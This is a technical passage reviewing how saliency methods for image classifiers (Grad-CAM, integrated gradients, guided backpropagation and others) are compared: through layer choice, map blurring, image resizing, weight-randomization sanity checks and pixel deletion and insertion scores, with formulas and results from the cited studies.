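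These results show why a map that looks right is weak evidence. Grad-CAM appears to spread its highlight beyond the cells that determined the score, and the extra area often happens to cover more of the object. For two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans, however, the spread instead put the highlight on the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The Grad-CAM map could lead a doctor to reject a model that was using the right organ.

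However, HiResCAM's guarantee applies to grid cells rather than pixels. Draelos and Carin describe the method as highlighting only the locations the model used, but a cell's receptive field can extend beyond the cell, so its value may come partly from pixels elsewhere. The proof covers only the last step of the network, not how the preceding layers produced the values in each cell.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

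Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolution, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier, and they measure how much of its advantage comes from the choice of layer.

Each test image is a 448-by-448-pixel grid of four ImageNet photographs, arranged 2 by 2. Only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence were used. The localization score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the class being explained. A map with evenly spread attribution would score 0.25.

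In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the grid as one picture. High attribution outside the target photograph could then be correct, because a dog of one breed may well add to the score for another breed. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three photographs can't affect that classifier's output, so any attribution they receive is wrong. A third version, DiPart, keeps separate classifiers but processes the grid as one picture, so receptive fields can reach into neighbouring photographs. In DiPart, the gradient methods' scores fell as the explained layer moved closer to the image.

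On the ordinary grids, gradient methods applied at the input image placed positive scores almost as often outside the target as inside it. At the final layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, so nearly the whole gap between these three methods came from the choice of layer. RISE, one of the methods that hide parts of the image, scored poorly at every layer.

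Part of this tie follows from the formulas. On a network like ResNet-18, which averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, gradient times input on those feature maps gives the same map as Grad-CAM does before removing negative scores. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives this map, because the slope of a linear function is the same at every point of the path. The comparison on VGG11, which has more layers after the convolutions, is therefore more informative.

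DiFull also showed the problem with averaging gradients. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and explained the classifier for the top-left one. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although the bottom-right photograph wasn't connected to that classifier and its gradients were all zero. This happened because the average gradient over the grid was still positive, and Grad-CAM applied it everywhere. Layer-CAM, which doesn't average the gradients, did not make this error. In an ordinary ResNet, both photographs would contribute to the score, so highlighting both would be right.

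#### Blurring the maps

Rao and colleagues then kept the layer fixed and blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian filter. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the image outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer once the filter was 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels. That standard deviation equals about four Grad-CAM cells, which are 16 pixels apart in VGG11's last convolutional layer.

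The effect is this large partly because the localization score counts only positive values. Suppose half the pixels in the target photograph score +3 and half −2, in a fine alternating pattern, while those in the other three photographs are split the same way between +2 and −3. The target receives only a third of the positive attribution. Blurring averages the pattern to +0.5 in the target and −0.5 elsewhere, apart from some leakage at the borders. This hardly changes each photograph's total attribution, but it raises the localization score to nearly 1.

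Blurring also made the methods more likely to score poorly on the same images. On VGG11, the rank correlation between the per-image localization scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The extended study of 2023 found a rise from 0.3 to 0.78 on VGG19. These correlations compare only one score per image from each method, so the two maps could still highlight different parts of the same photograph.

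The effect of blurring depended on the network. On ResNet-18, blurring also improved integrated gradients, but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which centres the values passing between layers around zero and so makes the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary. When they added it to VGG11, the benefit of blurring disappeared there too. On VGG11 without batch normalization, blurring the finished maps was enough to reverse the ranking between Grad-CAM and a method applied to the whole network. A benchmark that runs each method at its usual layer and smoothness mostly measures the effect of those two choices, at least for this group of methods.

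### Giving the same network a larger image

Enlarging the input image produces a finer Grad-CAM map. If a 224-pixel image is enlarged to 448 pixels, ResNet-50's last grid has 14 by 14 cells, and each cell covers 16 pixels of the original image instead of 32. In *FaceX*, a tool for finding biases in face classifiers, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) recommend resizing images to something like 512 pixels, even if the model was trained on smaller ones, provided the architecture allows it. They offer this as advice, not as an experimental result.

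The network's filters stay the same size when the photograph is enlarged. If the photograph doubles in width and height, a filter that responds to a dog's eye 10 pixels wide may respond weakly or not at all to the same eye at 20 pixels. The class score can therefore change. If the probability of "dog" drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the finer map explains the new prediction instead of the original one.

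CAMERAS, the method of Jalwana and colleagues, partly checks for this. It enlarges a 224-pixel image in seven steps to about 1,000 pixels, which refines the last grid to roughly 31 cells a side. At each size it records the last layer's feature maps and gradients and resizes both to 224 pixels, skipping any size at which the predicted class changes. It then averages the feature maps and the gradients over the remaining sizes, multiplies the two averages cell by cell, and adds up the products. Jalwana and colleagues report little difference between five and ten steps, and little gain beyond 1,000 pixels.

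The maps were tested with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. The table gives the percentage of hits on two sets of photographs. The first row is for a method that always points to the centre of the image.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
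| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

The 12.6-point gain on COCO with ResNet-50 fits the idea that the coarse grid was causing misses, since objects in COCO are often small and a peak at the nearest of 49 cell centres can easily land beside them. VGG16 gains almost nothing, which Jalwana and colleagues attribute to the network's weaker performance. It may also have had less to gain, because its last convolutional layer has a finer grid.

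CAMERAS modifies Grad-CAM by using several image sizes and individual gradients instead of their average. On ResNet-50, using individual gradients should have no effect if the score is taken before the softmax and the feature maps just before the pooling, because all the gradients in a feature map are then equal. CAMERAS would then average Grad-CAM maps from several image sizes before removing their negative scores, and the improvement would come entirely from the larger images.

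It is less clear whether those larger images give a better map of the original prediction. Jalwana and colleagues argue that accuracy must improve with image size, because interpolation has smaller gaps to fill. This follows only if the maps at all sizes are samples of one true map. But different features in the network respond when a dog is enlarged, so there may be no single true map. The check on the predicted class catches only the worst cases, since the class can stay the same while its probability falls by half. Reporting the probability at each size next to the map would take no extra computation, because the method already runs the network at every size.

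### Retraining at each size

Retraining the network for each image size removes the mismatch between the filters and the photograph, but every map then comes from a different model. In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet-121 five times, at image sizes from 64 to 1,024 pixels, on chest X-rays from a collection of 112,120 labelled with 14 findings. For eight of these findings, a small set of test images also had boxes drawn around the finding.

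Wollek and colleagues measured classification by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the finding above one without it. To score the Grad-CAM maps, they kept everything above half the maximum and drew a box around each connected region. They counted a hit if a box overlapped the annotated one by at least 10 per cent, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

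The table shows the smallest finding, nodules, and the largest, an enlarged heart. The grid and cell sizes follow from DenseNet-121's total stride of 32. Cell sizes are in pixels of the 1,024-pixel X-ray.

| Training size | Grid | Cell side | Nodule AUC | Nodules hit, of 18 | Heart AUC | Hearts hit, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 × 2 | 512 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.858 | 18 |
| 128 | 4 × 4 | 256 | 0.719 | 0 | 0.900 | 24 |
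| 256 | 8 × 8 | 128 | 0.761 | 0 | 0.906 | 27 |
| 512 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.780 | 5 | 0.909 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 0.803 | 11 | 0.908 | 15 |

For nodules, the predictions and the maps improved together. Wollek and colleagues conclude that at low resolution the model can't detect the nodule properly and relies on spurious features. They mention that the overlap rule penalizes very large boxes, but at low resolution it also makes a hit on an average-sized nodule impossible. After bilinear interpolation, a region above half the maximum is at least one cell wide. At a training size of 128, the smallest possible box therefore covers $256^2=65{,}536$ pixels of the full-size X-ray, while the average nodule box covers 5,527. Even a map that highlighted exactly the right cell would overlap by only 8.4 per cent and count as a miss. At 64 pixels the maximum overlap is 2.1 per cent.

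So the zeros at the two smallest sizes are almost no evidence of what the model used. The zero at 256 pixels is more informative, because a single correct cell would overlap an average nodule by 34 per cent and count as a hit. But a map that highlighted a block of four cells around the nodule would still fail. Wollek and colleagues also inspected maps by eye and saw low-resolution models highlighting the wrong places, which supports their conclusion, though 18 X-rays is a small sample.

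For enlarged hearts, increasing the image size from 256 to 1,024 pixels barely changed the classification AUC, from 0.906 to 0.908, but the map's hits fell from 27 to 15. Its precision, which also penalizes extra boxes, fell from 0.946 to 0.242. Wollek and colleagues inspected the maps and found that the high-resolution model highlighted only parts of the right region. The grid may also account for much of this. To reach 10 per cent overlap with an average heart box, a box needs to cover about one cell at 256 pixels and about 18 cells at 1,024.

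AUC summarizes the whole test set, so an unchanged AUC doesn't show that the predictions for these 28 patients stayed the same. Each image size also had only one trained model, and Woerl and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that maps vary between copies of a network even at a fixed image size. A simple control would be to shrink the 1,024-pixel model's map from 32 by 32 cells to 8 by 8 before drawing the boxes. If most of the hearts became hits again, the grid, rather than the model, would be responsible.

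Comparable measurements appear to be missing for pathology slides, vision transformers and the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The vision-language models may need their own experiments, because many of them cut a large image into tiles before processing it. Changing the image size can therefore move the tile boundaries as well as change the object's apparent size.

### Cropping and shifting

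Cropping can change a prediction by removing context. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water around them, as in an example from Draelos and Carin, cropping out the water lowers the "boat" score. The new map can only highlight the boat, and once rescaled to its own maximum, it may look more convincing than the original map.

Cropping can also change the score without changing the evidence. Suppose 10 of ResNet-50's 49 cells each contribute 5 to a class and the rest contribute nothing. The network averages over the cells, so the class score is $50/49\approx 1.0$. Cropping the image to 160 pixels leaves 25 cells. If the crop keeps all 10 contributing cells and their values don't change, the score rises to $50/25=2.0$, but the rescaled map of those cells looks the same.

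In reality their values would change somewhat. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros so that their filters can operate at the edge, and a crop moves these zeros closer to the object. Cropping also changes which pixels the strided layers sample, unless the crop lines up with the grid. No published experiment appears to have separated these effects by cropping photographs, holding the model fixed and tracking both the map and the class score.

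The nearest evidence comes from shifting the image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) shifted small pictures of clothing so that whatever left one edge re-entered at the opposite edge. This keeps all the content and avoids the complications of a crop. They used a convolutional network whose output doesn't change under these shifts, so a correct map should move with the picture. They measured the average cosine similarity between the map of the shifted picture and the shifted map of the original.

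The plain gradient passes by a short argument. Let $P$ be the matrix that moves the pixels. If $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every picture, differentiating both sides gives $P^{T}\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$, and therefore

$$\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x).$$

Integrated gradients and occlusion also pass the test if the baseline or fill value looks the same after the shift, as any constant colour does. A blurred copy of the picture should also work as a baseline, because it moves with the picture. Gradient Shap, which uses random baselines, failed.

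The results were much worse for networks whose predictions change slightly when the image shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the final pooling with a layer that retains position information, then trained the network on randomly shifted images so that its predictions stayed almost constant. The maps no longer shifted reliably with the image. In another experiment, a network's predictions stayed nearly unchanged under rotations and reflections throughout training, but its gradients stopped rotating and reflecting with the image.

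A function's slope can vary widely even where its value barely changes, as with the small, fast ripple in the SmoothGrad example. When comparing maps of two crops or sizes, it is therefore necessary to check that the prediction stayed the same, but gradient-based maps can differ even if it did.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid also changes the heatmap's shape when the shift is smaller than a cell. Suppose all the evidence for a class falls in one cell, and a shift of 16 pixels splits it equally between two. After interpolation and rescaling, the highlighted region widens from 64 to 96 pixels, although the object's size and the pooled class score haven't changed.

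Averaging can reduce this dependence on where the grid happens to fall. Augmented Grad-CAM, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes it, draws coarse maps for several transformed copies of an image and combines them into one sharper map. With shifted copies, one would move each map back before averaging:

$$\bar{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{P\in G}P^{-1}L(Px),$$

where $G$ is the set of shifts and $L$ is the map. The user then has to choose the set of shifts, and as Crabbé and van der Schaar caution about averages of this kind, the procedure makes sense only if the model itself treats the copies alike. If the class score varies from copy to copy, the result mixes explanations of different outputs.

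## Randomizing the network: the sanity checks of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the attribution method fixed and randomized the network's weights to erase what it had learned, whereas most of the comparisons so far changed a setting and used the same network. A map that hardly changes afterward can't explain what the network learned. They also compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked very similar to those outlines.

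### Random weights

The parameter randomization test begins with a trained network's map for one image and one class. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of the output layer with random numbers and drew the map again. They then randomized the layers below, adding one at a time, until no learned weights remained. After each step they compared the new map with the original. In a variant, they randomized a single layer at a time and kept all the others intact.

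The largest network in their main experiments was an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and they randomized it in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained once on MNIST digits and once on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between maps by rank correlation, using both signed scores and absolute values, and on ImageNet also by SSIM and edge directions. Gradient maps compared with pure noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so unrelated maps should score about zero.

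The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random values replaced the learned weights. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. In a separate demonstration, Adebayo and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays with maps from a fully random network, and the two were virtually indistinguishable.

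For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after many blocks had been randomized. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when compared by SSIM, edge directions or the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

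SmoothGrad's map also changed a great deal, but it didn't turn into pure noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the result as a noisy edge detector.

### Shuffled labels

The data randomization test requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of them. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

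The plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlighted regions became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for those of a properly trained network.

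### Why the object stays visible

With gradient times input, black pixels score zero, so a white digit on black shows through whatever the gradient is. Suppose the digit covers a share $q$ of the image and the gradients of two random networks are independent noise. The digit's pixels then score positive or negative at random in both maps, and the signed rank correlation is zero on average. With absolute values, all the background pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the correlation is

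$$\rho=\frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q)+q^2}.$$

For a digit that covers a fifth of the image, the correlation is 0.98, although the two networks have nothing in common. If all the digit's pixels are equally bright, leaving out the background reduces it to zero. Adebayo and colleagues similarly multiplied images by random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially when much of the image was zero.

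With integrated gradients, the baseline determines which parts of the image can still appear in the map after the network is randomized. A black baseline can preserve the bright parts, a white one the dark parts, and a blurred one the edges.

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but it can partly reconstruct it. Take a layer of random filters $w_k$ applied to a patch $x$ of the image. A filter is active if $w_k\cdot x>0$, and the output adds up the active filters' responses with random weights $v_k$. The plain gradient is

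$$\sum_k v_k\,\mathbf{1}[w_k\cdot x>0]\,w_k .$$

The weights $v_k$ are as often negative as positive, so the terms cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the terms with negative $v_k$, so there is no such cancellation. Every remaining filter points partly in the direction of the patch, because only those filters are active. For normally distributed filter weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x>0]\big]=\frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert x\rVert},$$

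so adding up many of them redraws the patch. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who concluded that guided backpropagation seems to recover part of its input.

Even the plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained convolutional network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that sums one small filter's positive responses over the image. In an evenly coloured area, the filter is either active everywhere or inactive everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of activity changes, and the gradient changes with it. This may be why SmoothGrad's map ended up tracing edges.

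### Signs and display

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, had made a broader claim. It reported that explanations from networks with random weights were similar to those from networks with learned weights, both visually and by rank correlation, over 200 test images per dataset.

In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this finding to choices in the analysis, such as ignoring the signs of the scores. When they drew positive and negative scores separately for an MNIST "8", parts of the digit changed sign as the network became random. Rescaling each map had also hidden a change in the size of the scores. The sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero as the randomized network's confidence in the original label fell.

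Adebayo and colleagues therefore reported both signed and absolute correlations in the later paper, but defended rescaling the maps. They argue that people usually can't see the sum of the scores in a picture, so it doesn't affect how they perceive the map. That defence applies to the picture, while Sundararajan and Taly's objection still holds for the scores themselves. The scores of integrated gradients depend strongly on the weights, but a rescaled heatmap of their absolute values can hide that dependence. The test's result therefore applies to a method together with a way of displaying it. This matters on ImageNet, where Smilkov and colleagues got clearer gradient pictures from absolute values.

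### Tasks on which both maps should look alike

In their workshop paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the maps of a trained and a random network may be similar because both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of almost any network that responds to the image will highlight the digit. As evidence that random networks respond in useful ways, they cite an experiment in which features from a random convolutional network were good enough to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2 per cent. The objection seems to apply to shuffled labels too, since a network that memorizes digits still has to use their strokes to tell them apart.

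Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- They paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name the one that belonged to the first of two groups of classes. It reached about 77 per cent.

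Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks, as did the plain gradient. For the paired photographs, the trained network's maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while the random network's maps highlighted both.

This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, although it consists of example maps judged by eye. It doesn't help someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, for which maps from the trained and randomized networks still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement, tested carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on image and text classifiers. They too found that the same method could perform very differently when the model and task changed, according to *Shortcomings of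 Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

### What top-down randomization preserves

Binder and colleagues first criticize the order of randomization, which leaves the lower layers with their learned weights until the last step. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it. A correct map should therefore give the lake a score near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized, which makes the two maps more alike.

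Strongly activated features also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another, and a random layer gives each a normally distributed weight with a mean of zero. When the larger one contributes positively, the chance that the smaller one contributes even more is

$$\frac12-\frac{\arctan 5}{\pi}\approx 0.06 .$$

Places in the image with large activations will therefore probably dominate the map even though the weights in later layers are random. Skip connections in networks such as ResNet preserve even more of the original activations, because they copy them past the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

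These objections weaken any conclusion drawn from the intermediate steps. They have less force at the last step, where guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same map in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. Because of these objections, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which studies a method for explaining distances between embeddings, randomized the layers in several orders. Randomizing just one layer removed the structure in its maps, whether the randomization started at the top or the bottom of the network.

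Randomizing all of a network's weights still leaves its architecture in place. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that maps from a fully random ResNet34 had slightly better deletion scores than a map of random noise.

### Why noisy maps score well

In these tests, a method scores better the less similar its maps are before and after the network is randomized. A method that ignored both the image and the network and returned fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the two maps aren't negatively related, SSIM is smallest when their covariance is zero. They show the same for rank correlation, and that mean squared difference has a corresponding flaw.

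Noise can also help a method that does use the network pass the randomization test. Suppose a map consists of an outline that survives randomization and a fluctuating part that doesn't, with four times the variance of the outline. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is $1/(1+4)=0.2$. If averaging over 50 noisy copies of the image divides the variance of the fluctuations by 50, the correlation rises to $1/(1+0.08)\approx 0.93$, because the fluctuations no longer mask the outline that both maps share.

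Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation scores worse than gradient methods on randomization tests but better on a faithfulness measure based on covering parts of the image. They concluded that researchers can use randomization to check whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not use it to rank methods that pass.

Cosine similarity, another measure, can be high even when two maps are unrelated. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, reports that one map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 after full randomization. The rank correlation between the two maps had turned negative, and their highest-scoring tenths overlapped by 10.9 per cent, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps with no negative scores tend to have this problem. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary by 20 per cent around the same average, their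 cosine similarity is $1/(1+0.2^2)\approx 0.96$.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but keeps the rank correlation of absolute values. This solves little, because Binder and colleagues' proof also covers rank correlation, and they recommend signed scores.

### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomized one, and randomizes from the bottom up. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 50 copies strongly increased the SSIM for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed it for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and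 from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise therefore explains part of the gradient's original advantage, but most of the spread between methods remains.

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when every weight becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

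Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the random network. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered as the model does. Under this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method ranked first on every network and dataset, and Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below random scores.

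Entropy doesn't account for where the scores are, because it is computed from a histogram. If Grad-CAM highlighted a dog before randomization and an identically shaped patch of grass afterwards, the entropy would be the same and the method would score zero, even though the map had changed.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the smooth version averaged 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65 over 16 combinations of data, network and methods, slightly better than the original test's 0.61.

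### Passing does not select a setting

A linear classifier with weights $w$ shows why the tests can't be used to choose a noise level or a baseline. SmoothGrad returns $w$ at every noise level, and integrated gradients returns $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ for an image $x$ and any baseline $x'$. Randomizing the weights scrambles the signs in all these maps, so every noise level passes the tests, as does every baseline that differs from the image. In deep networks the maps vary with the noise level and baseline, but all of them are computed from the weights, so randomizing the weights can change them all.

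For the photograph of the butterfly on a leaf, attribution maps made with a black baseline and a blurred baseline could both pass the sanity checks and still assign different importance to the leaf. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

The similarity score varies with some settings, which makes it a poor guide to choosing them. Testing the plain gradient with Smooth MPRT amounts to testing SmoothGrad with $N$ samples, so Hedström and colleagues' experiments with different values of $N$ also cover SmoothGrad's sample count. For gradient methods, the score changed steeply up to about 50 samples and varied only slightly from there to 300. Averaging raised the similarity, so choosing the sample count with the lowest score would mean choosing the noisiest map.

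A coarse map grid has a similar effect. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing the sanity checks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that coarse maps remained structurally more similar to the originals after randomization. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM in five-pixel windows. A map enlarged from a coarse grid is almost flat within such a window, so the constants in the SSIM formula can raise the score regardless of what the map highlights.

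A failed test is more informative than a passed one. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a method with a setting called the split layer, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG16. The maps hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, and they were more stable the deeper the split layer was. Such maps can't show what those three layers learned, though they could still reflect the lower layers, which kept their weights.

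Between these extremes, no agreed threshold separates a pass from a failure. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.28 between its maps before and after full randomization on 100 ImageNet images, a fairly clear pass. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.56 for a steering model and still concludes that its maps depend substantially on the trained weights. It attributes the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input.

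Comparing maps from two trained networks would give these numbers a reference point. In the retraining experiment by Woerl and colleagues, equally accurate copies of a network had very different gradients but similar Grad-CAM maps. Because the gradient changes so much between two good networks, it will almost certainly change when one of them is randomized. A large drop in similarity would therefore be stronger evidence for Grad-CAM than for the gradient.

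Another useful control is to compare the maps with the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather model and measures how closely the maps from the trained model and from five randomized ones resemble the input. With an image classifier, one could repeat the comparison for each baseline, using $|x-x'|$ in place of the input. If the maps from the trained and random networks resembled $|x-x'|$ equally closely, their visible shape would probably come from the image and the baseline.

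## Deleting and inserting pixels: scores that depend on the fill value

Deletion and insertion scores test, on the trained network, whether the pixels a map ranks highest are the ones the network uses. A randomization test shows only whether the map depends on the network's weights. Most of the accuracy figures in the comparisons of integrated-gradients paths, noise levels and spatial filters came from deletion and insertion scores, so the scores' weaknesses also affect those comparisons.

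### The procedure

To calculate a deletion score:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the first few with the fill value, run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image consists of fill.
4. Plot the class score against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because it means that the class score fell soon after the highest-ranked pixels disappeared. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls this procedure pixel flipping. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. If the ranking is $u_1,\dots,u_d$ and $x_{[A]}$ is the image with the pixels in $A$ replaced, the two scores are

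$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x_{[u_1,\dots,u_k]}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x_{[u_{k+1},\dots,u_d]}\big).$$

After insertion restores the top $k$ pixels, the lowest-ranked $d-k$ are still missing. Insertion therefore produces the same images, in reverse order, as a deletion run that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

The user has to choose the fill value, how many pixels to replace at a time, and whether $f$ is the class score before or after the softmax.

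### Two pixels and two fill values

Even for a linear model, the fill value can decide which map scores best. Let $f=3x_1+x_2$ and the image be $(0.2,\,1)$, so $f=1.6$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the fill value $b$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-b)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight.

| Fill value | Drop from replacing $x_1$ | Drop from replacing $x_2$ | Best pixel to delete first |
|---|---|---|---|
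| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | $x_2$ |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | either |
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | $x_1$ |

The plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first because $x_1$ has the larger weight, while gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first, with 1.0 against 0.6. Gradient times input therefore does better on the test when the fill is 0, and the plain gradient does better when the fill is −0.5. Both fills are plausible, since in a pipeline that subtracts the average colour, 0 might be mid-grey and −0.5 a darker grey.

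The drop $w_i(x_i-b)$ is also the score that integrated gradients assigns to pixel $i$ from the baseline $b$. So for a linear model, the best map in a deletion test is always the integrated-gradients map whose baseline matches the fill. Sturmfels and colleagues saw something similar in a deep network when their blurred baseline did well in a test that blurred the pixels.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for linear models. The first pixel deleted is missing from all $d$ altered images, the next from $d-1$, and so on, so deleting pixels in descending order of how much each one lowers the model's output gives the lowest deletion score. With a fill of zero, deleting pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, occlusion with zeros and RISE all rank pixels in that order, so they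 tie for the best score.

Their second proposition contains a sign error. They claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the lowest deletion score when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The noise averages ½, so on average it changes the output by $+w_i/2$, an increase when the weight is positive. Disturbing pixels in order from smallest to largest signed weight therefore gives the lowest score, and this is the reverse of the gradient's order. In the example, starting with $x_1$ gives average outputs of 3.1 and then 3.6, while starting with $x_2$ gives 2.1 and then 3.6. The proposition would hold for noise between −1 and 0.

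The wider conclusion still holds despite the error, because the best order depends on $w_ix_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ alone in the other. However, Picard and colleagues' experiments replace pixels with uniform noise instead of adding it. The average drop is then $w_i(x_i-½)$, which matches integrated gradients from a mid-grey baseline but neither of the two groups in the propositions.

### Eleven fill values

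Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion score. They repeated the test with 11 ways of filling the deleted pixels. Some fills were a single colour, such as zero or the dataset's average colour. Others were random noise, shuffled pixels from the same image, or versions of the image with its frequency components scrambled.

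The ranking of methods by deletion score changed with the fill. It was just as unstable across nine fills on a vision transformer. Anyone promoting a method could look for a fill that ranks it first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, a 2024 paper, treats such a search as an attack on the evaluation and shows that changing settings in seemingly harmless ways can greatly alter the outcome. As a defence, it proposes ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

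Rankings by insertion score were much steadier than rankings by deletion score on the ResNet-50 and slightly less steady on the transformer. Picard and colleagues still trust insertion less. They estimated how far out of distribution each altered image was by measuring its distance to the nearest training image in the network's features. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images close to it.

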